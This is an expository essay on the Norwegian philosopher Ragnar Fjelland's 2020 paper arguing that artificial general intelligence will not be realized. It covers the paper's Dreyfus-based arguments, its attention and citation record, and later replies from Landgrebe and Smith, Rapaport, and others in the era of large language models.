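# How Ragnar Fjelland's "Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized" was received and cited

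## What Fjelland argued in 2020

"Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized" is a paper by the Norwegian philosopher Ragnar Fjelland, published in 2020 in the journal *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*. Fjelland argues that computers will never acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning artificial intelligence with the breadth of human intelligence, because they are not in the world. They have no body, do not grow up in a culture, and do not act among things and people. The argument revives one that the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made against AI research in 1972. The paper was widely read. In *The Embeddings World and Artificial General Intelligence*, which proposes a way to reach AGI, the computer scientist Chehreghani (2022) summarized Fjelland as claiming that progress on specific tasks has brought AGI little closer and that AGI is impossible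 in principle.

According to the University of Bergen's *Ragnar Fjelland* page, Fjelland was born in 1947, took a master's degree in structural physics and then a degree in philosophy, and held a chair in the theory of science at Bergen from 1993 to 2014. He is now an emeritus professor. His publication list includes items on whether computers can make scientific discoveries (1997), the lived world and the world of science (2011), and whether people leave too much to machines (2017). The 2020 paper returns to all three themes.

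The opposite of AGI is artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), AI built for one task or area, such as a chess program. Neither term concerns consciousness. As Chehreghani notes, researchers have separate terms for that, strong and weak AI, and weak AI lacks human consciousness. Fjelland uses AGI to mean human-like generality and does not require consciousness. His thesis is therefore bolder than a denial that machines can have experiences, and what machines manage to do counts as evidence for or against it.

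### Dreyfus's original case

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, traced the hope for thinking machines back to Plato. Socrates asks Euthyphro for a standard by which to recognise pious actions, and Dreyfus took this as a request for what computer theorists call an effective procedure, a set of rules that settles what to do at each moment. According to Dreyfus, Plato held that a cook who works by taste has no knowledge, because the cook cannot state the instructions. Hobbes later described reasoning as reckoning, and Leibniz hoped to give every concept a number so that people could settle disputes by calculation. The digital computer gave people a machine with which to attempt this. Dreyfus granted that a computer can in principle reproduce any process that someone can spell out as instructions for handling discrete elements, but he disputed the assumption that people can spell out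 everything they know how to do.

Dreyfus's explanation of computers' limits relies heavily on the body. He pointed out that a listener hears each note as part of the melody from the start, rather than identifying the notes one by one and then inferring the melody. Similarly, someone looking at the front of a house sees a house with a back and an inside. A computer can only process information explicitly, so it must work from the details up to the whole. In his view, people do not have to do this because they have bodies that move, handle things and carry expectations about what comes next. He gave the example of someone who reaches for a glass of water and gets milk. The first sip tastes of neither. The liquid tastes of milk only once the drinker finds the right meaning, helped by the context of the meal, and only then can it taste fresh or sour. Dreyfus added that putting a computer on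 wheels and giving it manipulators would not give it a body in this sense.

Dreyfus limited his claim, as Anthony Oettinger of Harvard pointed out in his preface to the book. Dreyfus saw no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial agent with a body, provided that its components were sufficiently like those of a human being, but he thought it impossible to do so with a digital computer.

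*Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (Fjelland, 2024), which repeats several steps of the 2020 paper, summarizes Dreyfus's book as claiming that computers cannot acquire human-like intelligence because they lack a body, a childhood and a cultural practice. It also reports a well-known reply by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, that Dreyfus had shown only what rule-based systems without learning cannot do. Anyone who wants to revive Dreyfus's argument therefore has to show that it also applies to machines that learn, and Fjelland spends much of the 2020 paper on such machines.

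### Tacit knowledge and the game of Go

Fjelland begins from the premise that much human knowledge is tacit, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know how to do but cannot fully put into words. The usual example is riding a bicycle. A good cyclist keeps upright without being able to state the rule for doing so, and a beginner who memorised the rule would still fall off. Dreyfus later used the same example. *Diagnosing intuition*, an article on clinicians' judgement, recounts his view that such know-how does not reduce to "knowing that", such as knowing that two and two make four. If programming a computer means writing down rules, as it did in older AI, then knowledge that nobody can write down never gets into the program.

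Fjelland counts three famous machines that seem to contradict this as advances in ANI but not in AGI. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go master Lee Sedol in 2016. Fjelland thinks these machines are far from AGI and that improving them would not bring them closer. He argues that making a chess program better at chess, however many times, does not produce a machine that can also cook or console a friend.

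Fjelland accepts that AlphaGo, unlike the other two, shows that machines can handle some tacit knowledge. Strong Go players rely heavily on a feel for the board. Nobody wrote that feel into AlphaGo as rules; the program acquired its skill by training on games. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematics writer Dana Mackenzie write in *The Book of Why* (2018) that the program's own architects know that it works but not really why, which is close to the cyclist's position.

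He limits the concession to an idealised, mathematical world. A Go board has a fixed number of points, the rules determine which moves are legal, the final position determines who has won, and nothing off the board matters. Nobody has specified in advance what matters in a kitchen or a hospital ward. The limit is reasonable as a description of AlphaGo, but the concession still means that the tacitness of human knowledge does not rule out AGI by itself, since a machine can learn a skill that no one can put into words. Fjelland therefore has to show that something about the ordinary world prevents machines from learning to deal with it.

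### Causes and the mini-Turing test

His first candidate is causal knowledge, where he draws on Pearl and Mackenzie. They distinguish three abilities, which they picture as the rungs of a ladder: seeing, doing and imagining. In their example of a shop, P(floss | toothpaste) is the probability that a customer who is seen buying toothpaste also buys floss. The manager can estimate it from old receipts. P(floss | do(toothpaste)) concerns what will happen to floss sales if the manager sets a new price for toothpaste. Here estimates from old receipts can be wrong, because toothpaste may have been expensive last year due to a shortage that raised the price in every shop, whereas now only one shop is changing it. Imagining, the top rung, covers questions about what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

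The mini-Turing test checks whether a machine can manage all three. Alan Turing's original 1950 test asks whether a machine can pass for a human in a typed conversation. In Pearl and Mackenzie's version, the examiners encode a simple story for the machine and see whether it answers causal questions about it as easily as a three-year-old would. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) explains that the test is "mini" because the questions leave out perception and language, and the machine receives a suitable representation of the story ready-made.

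The main example is a firing squad. A court orders an execution, a captain passes on the order, and two soldiers, A and B, shoot. Both are perfect shots and fire only on command, so an observer who sees A fire can conclude that B fired as well. Suppose A decides to fire without waiting for the captain. The machine must cut the link between the captain and A, set A to "fires", and leave everything else unchanged. It should conclude that the prisoner dies and that B probably did not shoot. The last question is whether the prisoner, after an ordinary execution, would be alive if A had refused to fire. He would not, because B's bullet would have killed him. No number of records of past executions can yield these last two answers. In every record either all five events took place (the order, the signal, the two shots and the death) or none did, so the data never show A acting alone.

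Pearl and Mackenzie count roughly 30 million possible questions about only ten variables with two values each, too many for a machine to answer from a stored list. According to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), they therefore hold that a machine that answered every question correctly would understand causality.

Fjelland then argues that acquiring causal knowledge requires intervening in the world, as a child does by pushing cups off tables. He concludes that computers fail the mini-Turing test because they cannot intervene.

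Pearl and Mackenzie do not share this conclusion. They report that a computer already passes the test when it reasons with causal diagrams, which are drawings of dots and arrows like the one behind the firing-squad story. They also hold that a good enough causal model can sometimes predict the effect of an intervention from observations alone. They say that deep-learning systems will never answer questions about interventions as long as they use only observational data and have no causal model. In a newspaper essay published around the time of the book, Pearl and Mackenzie looked forward to a small revolution in AI once researchers combined data with causal reasoning.

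The test also fits Fjelland's purpose less well than it first appears to. Pearl and Mackenzie deliberately allow the machine to be given the story instead of learning it from experience, because they want to settle how to represent causal knowledge before asking how a machine might acquire it. Fjelland's objection is about how a machine acquires it. A computer could pass the mini-Turing test using a diagram drawn by a human, without ever having acted in the world, for example by pushing a cup off a table. The test therefore supports his argument about the systems of his day, which mostly fitted patterns to data, but his claim that general AI will never be realized also depends on his own premise that computers cannot act in the world.

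### The lifeworld and a handshake

That premise goes back ultimately to Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that starts from how things appear in experience. Fjelland explains the background again in his 2024 article. Galileo held that shape, size, position and motion are real because mathematics can describe them, while tastes, smells and colours exist only in the consciousness of living creatures. Husserl objected that Galileo had replaced the lifeworld, the everyday world that people share and that science presupposes, with a world of mathematical ideals. Physicists rely on the lifeworld when they find the laboratory, read a dial or trust a colleague. Like Husserl, Fjelland accepts Galileo's physics but rejects his metaphysics, and he thinks the case for AGI rests more on that metaphysics than on science. If reality were simply a mathematical structure,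 a world like that of Go would differ from ours only in size, and a large enough computer could master both.

Fjelland argued that understanding what people say requires sharing their lifeworld. He tested this on Mitsuku, a chatbot that worked largely from hand-written rules, by asking it whose hand it holds when two people shake hands. Mitsuku answered, called the question dumb, and could not say why.

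A person can answer this question without working anything out. Anyone who has shaken hands has felt the other person's hand in their own, and knows without a rule that each is holding the other's. That familiarity also makes the question sound silly, and an adult could easily explain that there is no reason to ask it because everybody knows the answer. Calling the question dumb was a very human reply, but Mitsuku lacked the familiarity with handshakes that would have made the remark meaningful. The exchange is weak evidence about computers in general, since it involves one question and one old-fashioned chatbot. It works better as an illustration of what Fjelland means by understanding, and of why a correct answer alone would not satisfy him.

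### What each claim rests on

The paper's conclusions differ in strength and in support. Some are empirical claims about particular systems, such as that Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo were narrow and that Mitsuku did not understand handshakes. A newer system that behaved differently would not make these claims false, but it could undermine forecasts based on them. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Dreyfus conceded that a catalogue of AI's failures does not prove intelligent machines impossible, though he thought optimists had to show how a program could capture, or do without, the human context of needing, wanting and giving.

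The claim that AGI is impossible in principle needs two further premises: that general intelligence requires being in the world, and that computers cannot be in it. The second is harder to defend. A robot arm moves things, so if acting on objects were enough, some computers would already be in the world. Fjelland can reply, as Dreyfus does, that wheels and manipulators do not make the right kind of body, and that a robot has had no childhood and belongs to no culture. This reply makes the second premise harder to refute but the first less obvious, since some kinds of general intelligence may not need a childhood. Fjelland's definition of AGI as human-like generality helps him here, but someone who cared only about the range of tasks a machine can do would have less reason to accept the first premise. And if he follows Dreyfus in limiting the claim to digital computers, it does not rule out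 general intelligence in an artificial creature made of something closer to flesh.

Fjelland also claims that believing in AGI is harmful. He argues that people who overrate machines and underrate human skill will replace something that works well with something worse. This argument needs a premise about people and institutions that his other premises do not supply. Fjelland's 2024 article develops the idea as the "degeneration effect", the tendency of skills to decay when nobody practises them. One of its cases is the passenger ship *Royal Majesty*, which left Bermuda for Boston in the spring of 1995 with the most modern navigation equipment. The antenna came out of position, and the ship drifted off course for about thirty hours before it ran onto a sandbar. The officer on duty had missed an important buoy but did not report this because he trusted the equipment. The danger arises even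 with a narrow machine like a ship's GPS, so it would be real even if AGI turned out to be possible.

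## Who read and cited the paper, and for what

Fjelland's *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020) drew far more attention online than most papers in its journal. Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research on news sites, blogs and social media, gives it an Attention Score of 752, based on a weighted count of those mentions. The journal's average is 25.4. The paper ranks tenth among the 2,731 outputs from the journal that Altmetric tracks, and first among the 84 published within six weeks of it. It ranks 26,725th among the nearly 26 million outputs in the whole database, roughly the top 0.1%. Altmetric last updated these figures after a mention on 11 April 2024, so they do not cover later discussion.

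The score measures only attention. A scornful post raises it as much as an admiring one, and people can share a paper without opening it. The title probably raised the score, since it makes a blunt prediction that anyone with a view on AI can agree or disagree with without reading further.

Altmetric also counts 458 X users who shared the paper. It classes 378 of them (83%) as members of the public, 66 as scientists and nine as science communicators, such as journalists and bloggers. It relies on what people write in their profiles, so a philosopher who doesn't mention the job there may well count as a member of the public. Among users whose country is known, the largest group, 70, was in the United States. Norway, where Fjelland works, is not among the nine countries that Altmetric lists by name.

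Mendeley, a program that researchers and students use to store papers, shows a different readership. There, 461 people had saved Fjelland's paper. Of these, 75 were in computer science, 35 in the social sciences, 33 in engineering, 23 in business and 12 in the arts and humanities. Although the paper builds on Husserl and Dreyfus, it has six times as many identifiable readers in computer science as in the humanities. The real gap may be smaller, because Altmetric lists 106 readers under "other", which could include philosophers, and gives no discipline for another 177. At least 143 of the 461 were students, about half of those whose status Altmetric lists. Perhaps many people use the paper as an introduction to the subject, but people don't read every paper they save, and a student may save one to attack it in an essay.

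Citations are better evidence of scholarly use. The academic search engine Scinapse listed 200 citations of Fjelland's paper on 30 April 2026, about 34 a year since publication. The number is suspiciously round, and databases differ in what they count, so it is safer to treat it as approximate. It is still substantial for a philosophical article, but it does not measure how many of the citing authors accept that AGI is impossible.

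### What citing authors take from it

Authors may cite a paper like this to define AGI, to show that somebody doubts AGI is possible, to support a point about bodies or tacit knowledge, or to argue against it. One has to read the sentence containing the citation to find out which.

Gao and Wang (2023), in *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research*, cite Fjelland's paper as one of three references for the definition of "narrow AI". They studied 74.6 million scientific publications and 7.1 million American patents to estimate how much AI helps research in different fields. In their introduction, they mention doubts about whether today's AI is good enough to advance science. They write that most current applications are "narrow AI", which tackles specifically defined problems and so may not suit the broad range of tasks that research involves.

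The sentence is about current applications and does not commit Gao and Wang to any view of what machines can do in principle. A few paragraphs earlier, they write of society preparing for AI that may outperform or even replace doctors, lawyers and composers. Their results don't depend on Fjelland's argument either, because AI can help with research by doing many separate tasks, without being general. They took pairs of verbs and nouns, such as "learn representation", from the titles of AI papers and patents, and checked how often the same pairs appeared in the titles of each field's publications. The more overlap there was, the more they expected AI to be able to help with the field's work. They found that the use of AI had grown especially fast since 2015 and that almost every discipline had some subfields that stood to benefit a great deal.

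In his introduction, Fjelland credits the term "artificial narrow intelligence" to a 2019 book by the science writer Janelle Shane. Authors who cite him for the term are using his paper as a convenient source for the distinction.

Chehreghani engages more with Fjelland's argument. The first citation comes at the end of a list of eight works by critics who think that machines cannot reach human-level intelligence, because human intelligence involves a body, common sense and tacit knowledge. Three of the works are by Dreyfus, and the others are by the philosopher John Searle, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, the physicist Roger Penrose, the AI researcher Ramón López de Mántaras, and Fjelland. Chehreghani therefore uses the citation both to show that people doubt AGI and to point to their reasons.

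The reasons differ more than the list suggests. According to Chehreghani's summaries, Weizenbaum held that prudence and wisdom are not algorithmic, while Mántaras argued only that programs still need common sense, which does not prove that they can never have it. The list includes Fjelland's conclusion but not his argument, which Chehreghani's literature review gives in two sentences at the end of the section on critics.

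Chehreghani then tries to answer the objection that computers are not in the world. Chehreghani calls this one of the strongest criticisms of AGI, but cites Dreyfus for it, not Fjelland. The answer relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, pictures or other objects so that related things get similar numbers. In Chehreghani's example, the embedding of "water" is close to that of "downward" and far from "upward", which would give a machine a piece of common sense. If researchers computed good embeddings for everything, the collection could serve as a world for machines. Each object would have a body there, defined by its embedding, and a program made of embeddings would be situated among these objects.

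This answer changes what "body" means. The drinker in Dreyfus's example expects water and is confused by milk, while a list of numbers has no expectations and cannot be thirsty. Fjelland could add that Chehreghani, like Husserl's Galileo, has replaced the lifeworld with a mathematical model.

One of Chehreghani's examples of common sense is that a knife cuts cheese but cheese does not cut a knife. Closeness between embeddings alone cannot represent which one does the cutting, because the distance between two embeddings is the same in both directions. Chehreghani suggests further embeddings, called connectors, for how objects are placed relative to each other. Something similar might work for cutting, but then the machine's common sense would have to come from more than closeness.

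Chehreghani is more persuasive in refusing to answer the question of AGI with a simple yes or no, and proposes listing the characteristics of human intelligence and asking how far machines can achieve each one. That suits the evidence better than a single verdict, since a machine could plausibly acquire common sense about water long before it had anything like a childhood. Fjelland's claim that AGI is impossible in principle matters little under this approach, which may be why Chehreghani reports the claim without arguing with it directly.

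Chehreghani describes Fjelland as reviewing the important critiques of AGI, and Scinapse also classifies the article as a review paper. Some other works may cite it because it gathers a debate of several decades into one recent article. This is a guess, since Gao and Wang's paper and Chehreghani's make up about one percent of the citations Scinapse counts. Neither paper is in AI ethics, academic philosophy or education, where authors might well use the article differently. A limited search found no citing passages in those three fields, though there may be many.

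### Two discussions online

The paper also came up outside scholarly publications, in a September 2021 discussion on Humanist, an email group for the digital humanities. Willard McCarty, an emeritus professor at King's College London, had quoted a call for essays that described AI as omnipresent in everyday life, from search engines to mobile news apps. He asked what this "AI" was, and whether scholars should study its impact without first questioning the concept.

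In *a will-o'-the-wisp*, a reply sent the same day, Royar (2021) wrote that Fjelland's paper could provide "some support" for the view that AGI is a target of hype. He copied the abstract, mentioned the historical overview, and quoted a passage from the introduction that distinguishes AGI from ANI and ends with "Advances in ANI are not advances in AGI." He thought the passage was a good summary of an idea that had been circulating on the list for weeks.

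The distinction helps with McCarty's question. Search engines and news apps are narrow AI, so their wide use is not evidence that general intelligence is near. But the last sentence of the passage goes further. One can accept the distinction and still leave open whether work on ANI might lead to AGI, for example if a learning method developed for games also worked for language. Fjelland needs an argument to rule this out, and the sentence is easy to mistake for part of the definition. Royar did not need the stronger claim for his own modest conclusion, because people can hype AGI whether or not it is possible.

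Participants in a web forum thread were more critical of Fjelland. They discussed the paper when few people yet had access to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. Several thought the obvious answer was to give a machine a robotic or simulated body and let it grow up and learn as a baby does. One participant objected that AI need not resemble human intelligence at all. Fjelland distinguishes AGI from strong AI, which would in principle be identical to human intelligence, and the participant thought this left room for a machine with human-level abilities that thought in a completely foreign way. Another pointed out that apes, birds, porpoises and cephalopods already have non-human intelligence.

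This objection is better than its setting might suggest, because Fjelland grants in his abstract that people can pursue human-like AI without assuming that machine intelligence is identical to human intelligence. If the two may differ, he has to explain why a machine would need the same kind of childhood and culture as a person to have the same breadth. The animal examples support the objection less well. An octopus shows that minds can differ from ours, but it has a body and has to find food and avoid predators, so it is in the world in a way that a computer arguably is not.

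Not everyone in the thread was against Fjelland. One participant thought that people could not design an intelligence unlike their own, because they can only build from patterns they understand. Another noted that a robot has to learn in real time, that a simulation leaves out much of what matters, including other people, and that a human baby starts with the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. The second participant's points are good reasons to expect building general AI to be slow and expensive, but not to think it impossible, and that participant said the paper "doesn't quite make it".

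### Whether it is a standard reference

The evidence suggests that the paper is a widely shared recent restatement of Dreyfus, which some authors cite when they need a sceptic or a definition. Despite this much attention and some 200 citations, the evidence doesn't support calling it the standard sceptical reference on AGI. If it were, authors who doubt AGI would be expected to cite it routinely, and critics would direct their replies at it. Chehreghani, who knew the paper and summarised it, still replied to Dreyfus.

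Some prominent sceptics do not cite Fjelland's paper. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody will build human-level AI in the next few decades, and their long reference list includes neither Fjelland nor Dreyfus. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any machine learning method, present or future. She must find a program whose behaviour is recognisably human, meaning that it beats chance by more than a negligible margin at picking things a person might do. They present a proof that this task is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem without the time required growing explosively as the cases get larger, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

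Their disagreement with Fjelland is deep enough to explain the omission. They grant for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program with human-like intelligence exists in principle, but they deny that anyone could find it in practice. Fjelland denies that such a program is possible even in principle. His argument would add nothing to their proof, and accepting it would mean giving up their starting assumption.

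They could also have cited him for the definition, as Gao and Wang did. Their introduction contrasts a chess program, which cannot do the dishes, with a person who can play chess, wonder why an opponent has angrily left the room, and later write about it in a novel. This is very close to Fjelland's contrast between ANI and AGI. But they cite older work by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, along with a book of their own, for the idea that human thinking is so hard to reproduce because of its generality.

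Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) also do not cite Fjelland in their review of how plausible scenarios of uncontrollable AI are. They examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it could wipe out humanity or do comparable damage. They criticise much of this literature for making bold claims with little support, and an argument that AGI is impossible would have been relevant to that criticism. They do cite an article by Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg on why AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, cannot become a general agent. But this omission matters less than the one by van Rooij and colleagues, because Bareis and his colleagues searched for papers that mention such things as existential risk, human extinction or rogue AI, and kept only those mainly about existential risk. A paper arguing that AGI will never exist has little reason to discuss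 that risk.

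## Objections and replies since large language models

Fjelland returned to the subject in 2024, after ChatGPT had made large language models (LLMs) familiar. LLMs are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. His article was part of a symposium in the journal *Cosmos + Taxis* on *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book by the mathematician and AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith.

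### An ally with a different argument

In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, Fjelland endorses Landgrebe and Smith's case against AGI. As he summarizes it, simulating a system on a computer requires a mathematical model of that system, and nobody can make a complete mathematical model of a complex system such as the brain. They conclude that AGI is mathematically impossible, not merely beyond current technology. Even a very primitive single-celled organism can't be completely modelled, because more than 100,000 biomolecules interact in it.

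Fjelland's 2020 argument was about bodies, childhood and culture, and it would stand even if someone wrote down equations for the brain. He nevertheless thinks that Landgrebe and Smith show Dreyfus to have been "basically right", and that ChatGPT has the weaknesses Dreyfus described fifty years earlier. He uses an example from their book: how long a speaker should pause depends on whether the occasion is a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, on the mood, on the other person's social standing, and on whether that person has just looked at a phone. Fjelland adds that because a computer is not in the world, it cannot in principle tell an object from a representation of it, and that chatbots will therefore always be unreliable.

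The example shows that conversation depends on the whole situation, which few people would dispute, but it does not rule out a program learning suitable pauses from recordings of people talking, much as AlphaGo learned to judge board positions. People misjudge pauses too, so the claim about unreliability needs a comparison with human speakers.

Fjelland disagrees with the subtitle of Landgrebe and Smith's book, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, because he thinks machines can do damage without being intelligent. He suggests that they could repair the book by changing the title and removing the subtitle and the last page. He also extends his worry about decaying skills to writing. Students learn mathematics by working through proofs, not by applying formulas they do not understand, and he thinks people similarly make knowledge their own by putting it into their own words. Someone who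 gets the text from ChatGPT skips that work.

They answered Fjelland in the same issue. They accepted what he wrote about Husserl and Galileo, and went further by calling modern science a form of metaphysics. They also agreed that skills decay, and mentioned that many drivers can no longer read maps. But they had written about whether people can create intelligence, and preferred to leave cultural criticism to others. Neither side had reason to examine the claim that computers cannot be in the world, since both already rejected AGI.

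### Machines that learn, and models that leave things out

Russell and Norvig objected that Dreyfus refuted only rule-based systems without learning. They wrote this before Fjelland's 2020 paper and named only Dreyfus, but the objection also applies to the argument from tacit knowledge that Fjelland shares with Dreyfus. Fjelland partly conceded the point when he discussed Go.

The best reply is that Dreyfus attributed the failures of AI to the lack of a body as well as to the use of rules, and a program does not acquire a body by learning from text. This saves the argument, but Dreyfus and Fjelland inferred what machines lacked from the failures of the machines of their day. If a machine without a body learns to do something they thought required one, their explanation of those failures becomes less likely.

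Rapaport (2024), a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, raised a more technical objection to Landgrebe and Smith's argument. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* distinguishes an "epistemic" cannot, meaning that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems, from a "logical" cannot, meaning that no mathematics ever could. Mathematicians have proved a logical cannot for the halting problem by showing that a contradiction follows if some program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith claim an impossibility of this strength, but Rapaport finds no such proof in their book. He finds only a survey of methods that fall short and an appeal to physicists who thought the necessary revolution in mathematics impossible, to which he replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

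Rapaport also doubts that AGI needs a complete model of anything. A self-driving car would be good enough if it had fewer serious accidents than human drivers. He quotes the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who wrote that every model has to leave things out, because anyone who took in everything would be too overwhelmed to act. Fjelland cites a later book by Smith for the claim that computers cannot tell objects from representations. If human thinking is also partial, the gaps in a computer's model do not separate it from a person, and Fjelland would need to appeal to something else, such as a person's bodily contact with things.

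Landgrebe and Smith replied that they had never asked for perfection. In their view, nobody can model, at any level of exactness, how a foraging parrot deals with a new situation. This corrects Rapaport's reading of them, but a limit on what we can know is still not a logical impossibility. Rapaport was criticizing their book, so his objection applies to Fjelland only through the endorsement. The 2020 paper raises a similar question, though, about whether putting a computer in the world is impossible or just hasn't been done yet.

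### The argument from an unpredictable world

Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends their position against newer objections and does not cite Fjelland. Its main concept is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if its average over one long history equals its average over many parallel histories.

They use a gamble to show how the average over many players can differ from one player's result over time. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who keeps going will win about half the time, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The player therefore loses about 5% a round, because √0.9 ≈ 0.949. Almost every player's wealth shrinks towards nothing while the average grows, so someone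 who knew only the average would badly misjudge their own prospects.

A learning program minimizes its average error on *n* examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how far the program's answer f(xᵢ) is from the right answer yᵢ. This average is a good estimate of the error on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing cases from outside that distribution, so excellent results in training don't guarantee good results on new cases.

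That is true, but a program without a guarantee may still succeed. People also learn from the past in a changing world. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to new situations without preparation, and say the brain has it. They are also materialists, so by their own account at least one physical system has this ability. They reply that engineers cannot build another such system because they cannot model the brain. Yet nobody had a complete model of language before training an LLM. Landgrebe and Smith accept that LLMs are partial models, for example of mostly correct syntax, but deny that anyone could ever model all of human cognition this way.

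They also consider an argument from physics that a universal quantum computer could simulate a brain, because the brain is a physical system and such a computer could simulate any finite physical system. They call the premise about simulation a conjecture and say that one would need the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment. This point is weak, since the simulation would presumably be as intelligent as the person, who cannot predict an open environment either.

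Landgrebe and Smith write in their discussion that simulating a brain may be possible in principle, but they assert the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. This claim is close to Rapaport's epistemic "cannot" and weaker than the mathematical impossibility they claim in their abstract. It would be enough to support the prediction in Fjelland's title, that general AI will not be realized, but not his claim that it is impossible in principle.

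Landgrebe and Smith also attack the benchmarks, or standard tests, that people cite as evidence of general ability. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some models could also reproduce reference solutions, which suggests that those solutions were in their training data. However, some tests rejected correct solutions, which made models look worse than they were. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad benchmarks weaken the evidence for AGI but do not show it to be impossible. They expect that machines tested on continually renewed material will fail on whatever is absent from their training.

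### Whether intelligence needs a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, challenge the central idea of Fjelland's 2020 paper. Grounding connects symbols to what they refer to, whereas they define embodiment as presence in physical space. They count an agent as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience. They argue that a program could meet these conditions in a digital environment that responds consistently to its actions. They agree with Fjelland that learning about causes requires intervention, but do not think the agent must intervene in the physical world.

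In one thought experiment, a language agent has to earn a certain amount of money online. It looks for code to fix or data to process, sells small programs, and compares what each activity pays. A human transfers money and gets the agent past bot checks, but contributes no ideas.

Ma and Narayanan do not cite Fjelland, but they answer Dreyfus and Polanyi. They treat tacit knowledge as a problem of bandwidth, because physical experience contains more information than words can convey. They argue that digital samples can reproduce a continuous signal, that human senses have limited resolution, and that machines can combine text with pictures and sound. Fjelland's best reply is that the drinker in Dreyfus's example, who expects water and gets milk, has plenty of information but momentarily lacks the right expectation. A more detailed recording of the milk would not supply that expectation, which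 Dreyfus traced to the body.

Ma and Narayanan also disagree with Fjelland less than the title suggests. They treat emotion, consciousness and the ability to create new goals as features of human intelligence that intelligence in general does not require. Fjelland could accept much of this and still deny that their agent is human-like. Ma and Narayanan concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition.

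Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, take the opposite position, also without citing Fjelland. In their example, the answer to "can I eat this banana?" depends on whose banana it is, on allergies, on whether the meal has begun, and on whether the banana is made of wax. Even judging ripeness ultimately relies on people having eaten similar bananas. They expect most discerning researchers to remain unconvinced that a machine has AGI until it has successfully controlled a robot for a long time in uncontrolled, real-world conditions. However, persuading researchers may take more than general intelligence requires.

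Tan and Jaiswal's examples support Fjelland's premise that general intelligence needs a world to act in. But they reject his other premise, that computers cannot be in one. They see embodiment as the way to build AGI, and their definition of embodiment includes acting in a virtual environment.

### The claim that AGI is already here

In early 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that current systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. People judge one another's intelligence by conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and they think machines should be judged the same way. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes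 parts of their commentary, with reactions from philosophers.

They attribute the demand for a body, which Fjelland shares, to unnamed critics. They answer that people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Hawking is a poor example to use against Fjelland, because he had a body, a childhood and a culture. The alien is a better one, although it too would presumably have grown up somewhere. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that the four define AGI by what humans can do, yet call it an anthropocentric bias to include tasks that involve movement.

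The objection that helps Fjelland most comes from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who argued that an enormous table of questions and answers could in principle pass any typed test without being intelligent. He concluded that good answers are only evidence of intelligence, to be weighed with everything else one knows, including that a computer did not grow up or go to school. Fjelland considers a childhood necessary, whereas Maudlin treats its absence as evidence against intelligence, which other evidence about how a machine works might outweigh. Maudlin's position is easier to defend, but it does not show that AGI is impossible.

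### What current systems can do

Fjelland's 2020 examples were machines built for one purpose, whereas current models are much broader. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that LLMs achieve breakthroughs in mathematics, programming and science, including AI-assisted work on the Navier–Stokes problem and the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Landgrebe and Smith still called ChatGPT narrow in 2024, arguing that it can respond only to prompts related to its training material, but this stretches "narrow" to cover systems far broader than a chess program. This breadth does not prove that current models have AGI, but it makes Deep Blue and Watson poor guides to what computers can become.

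To look for weaknesses in AI models, Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions chosen because people find them easy, also revealed consistent weaknesses.

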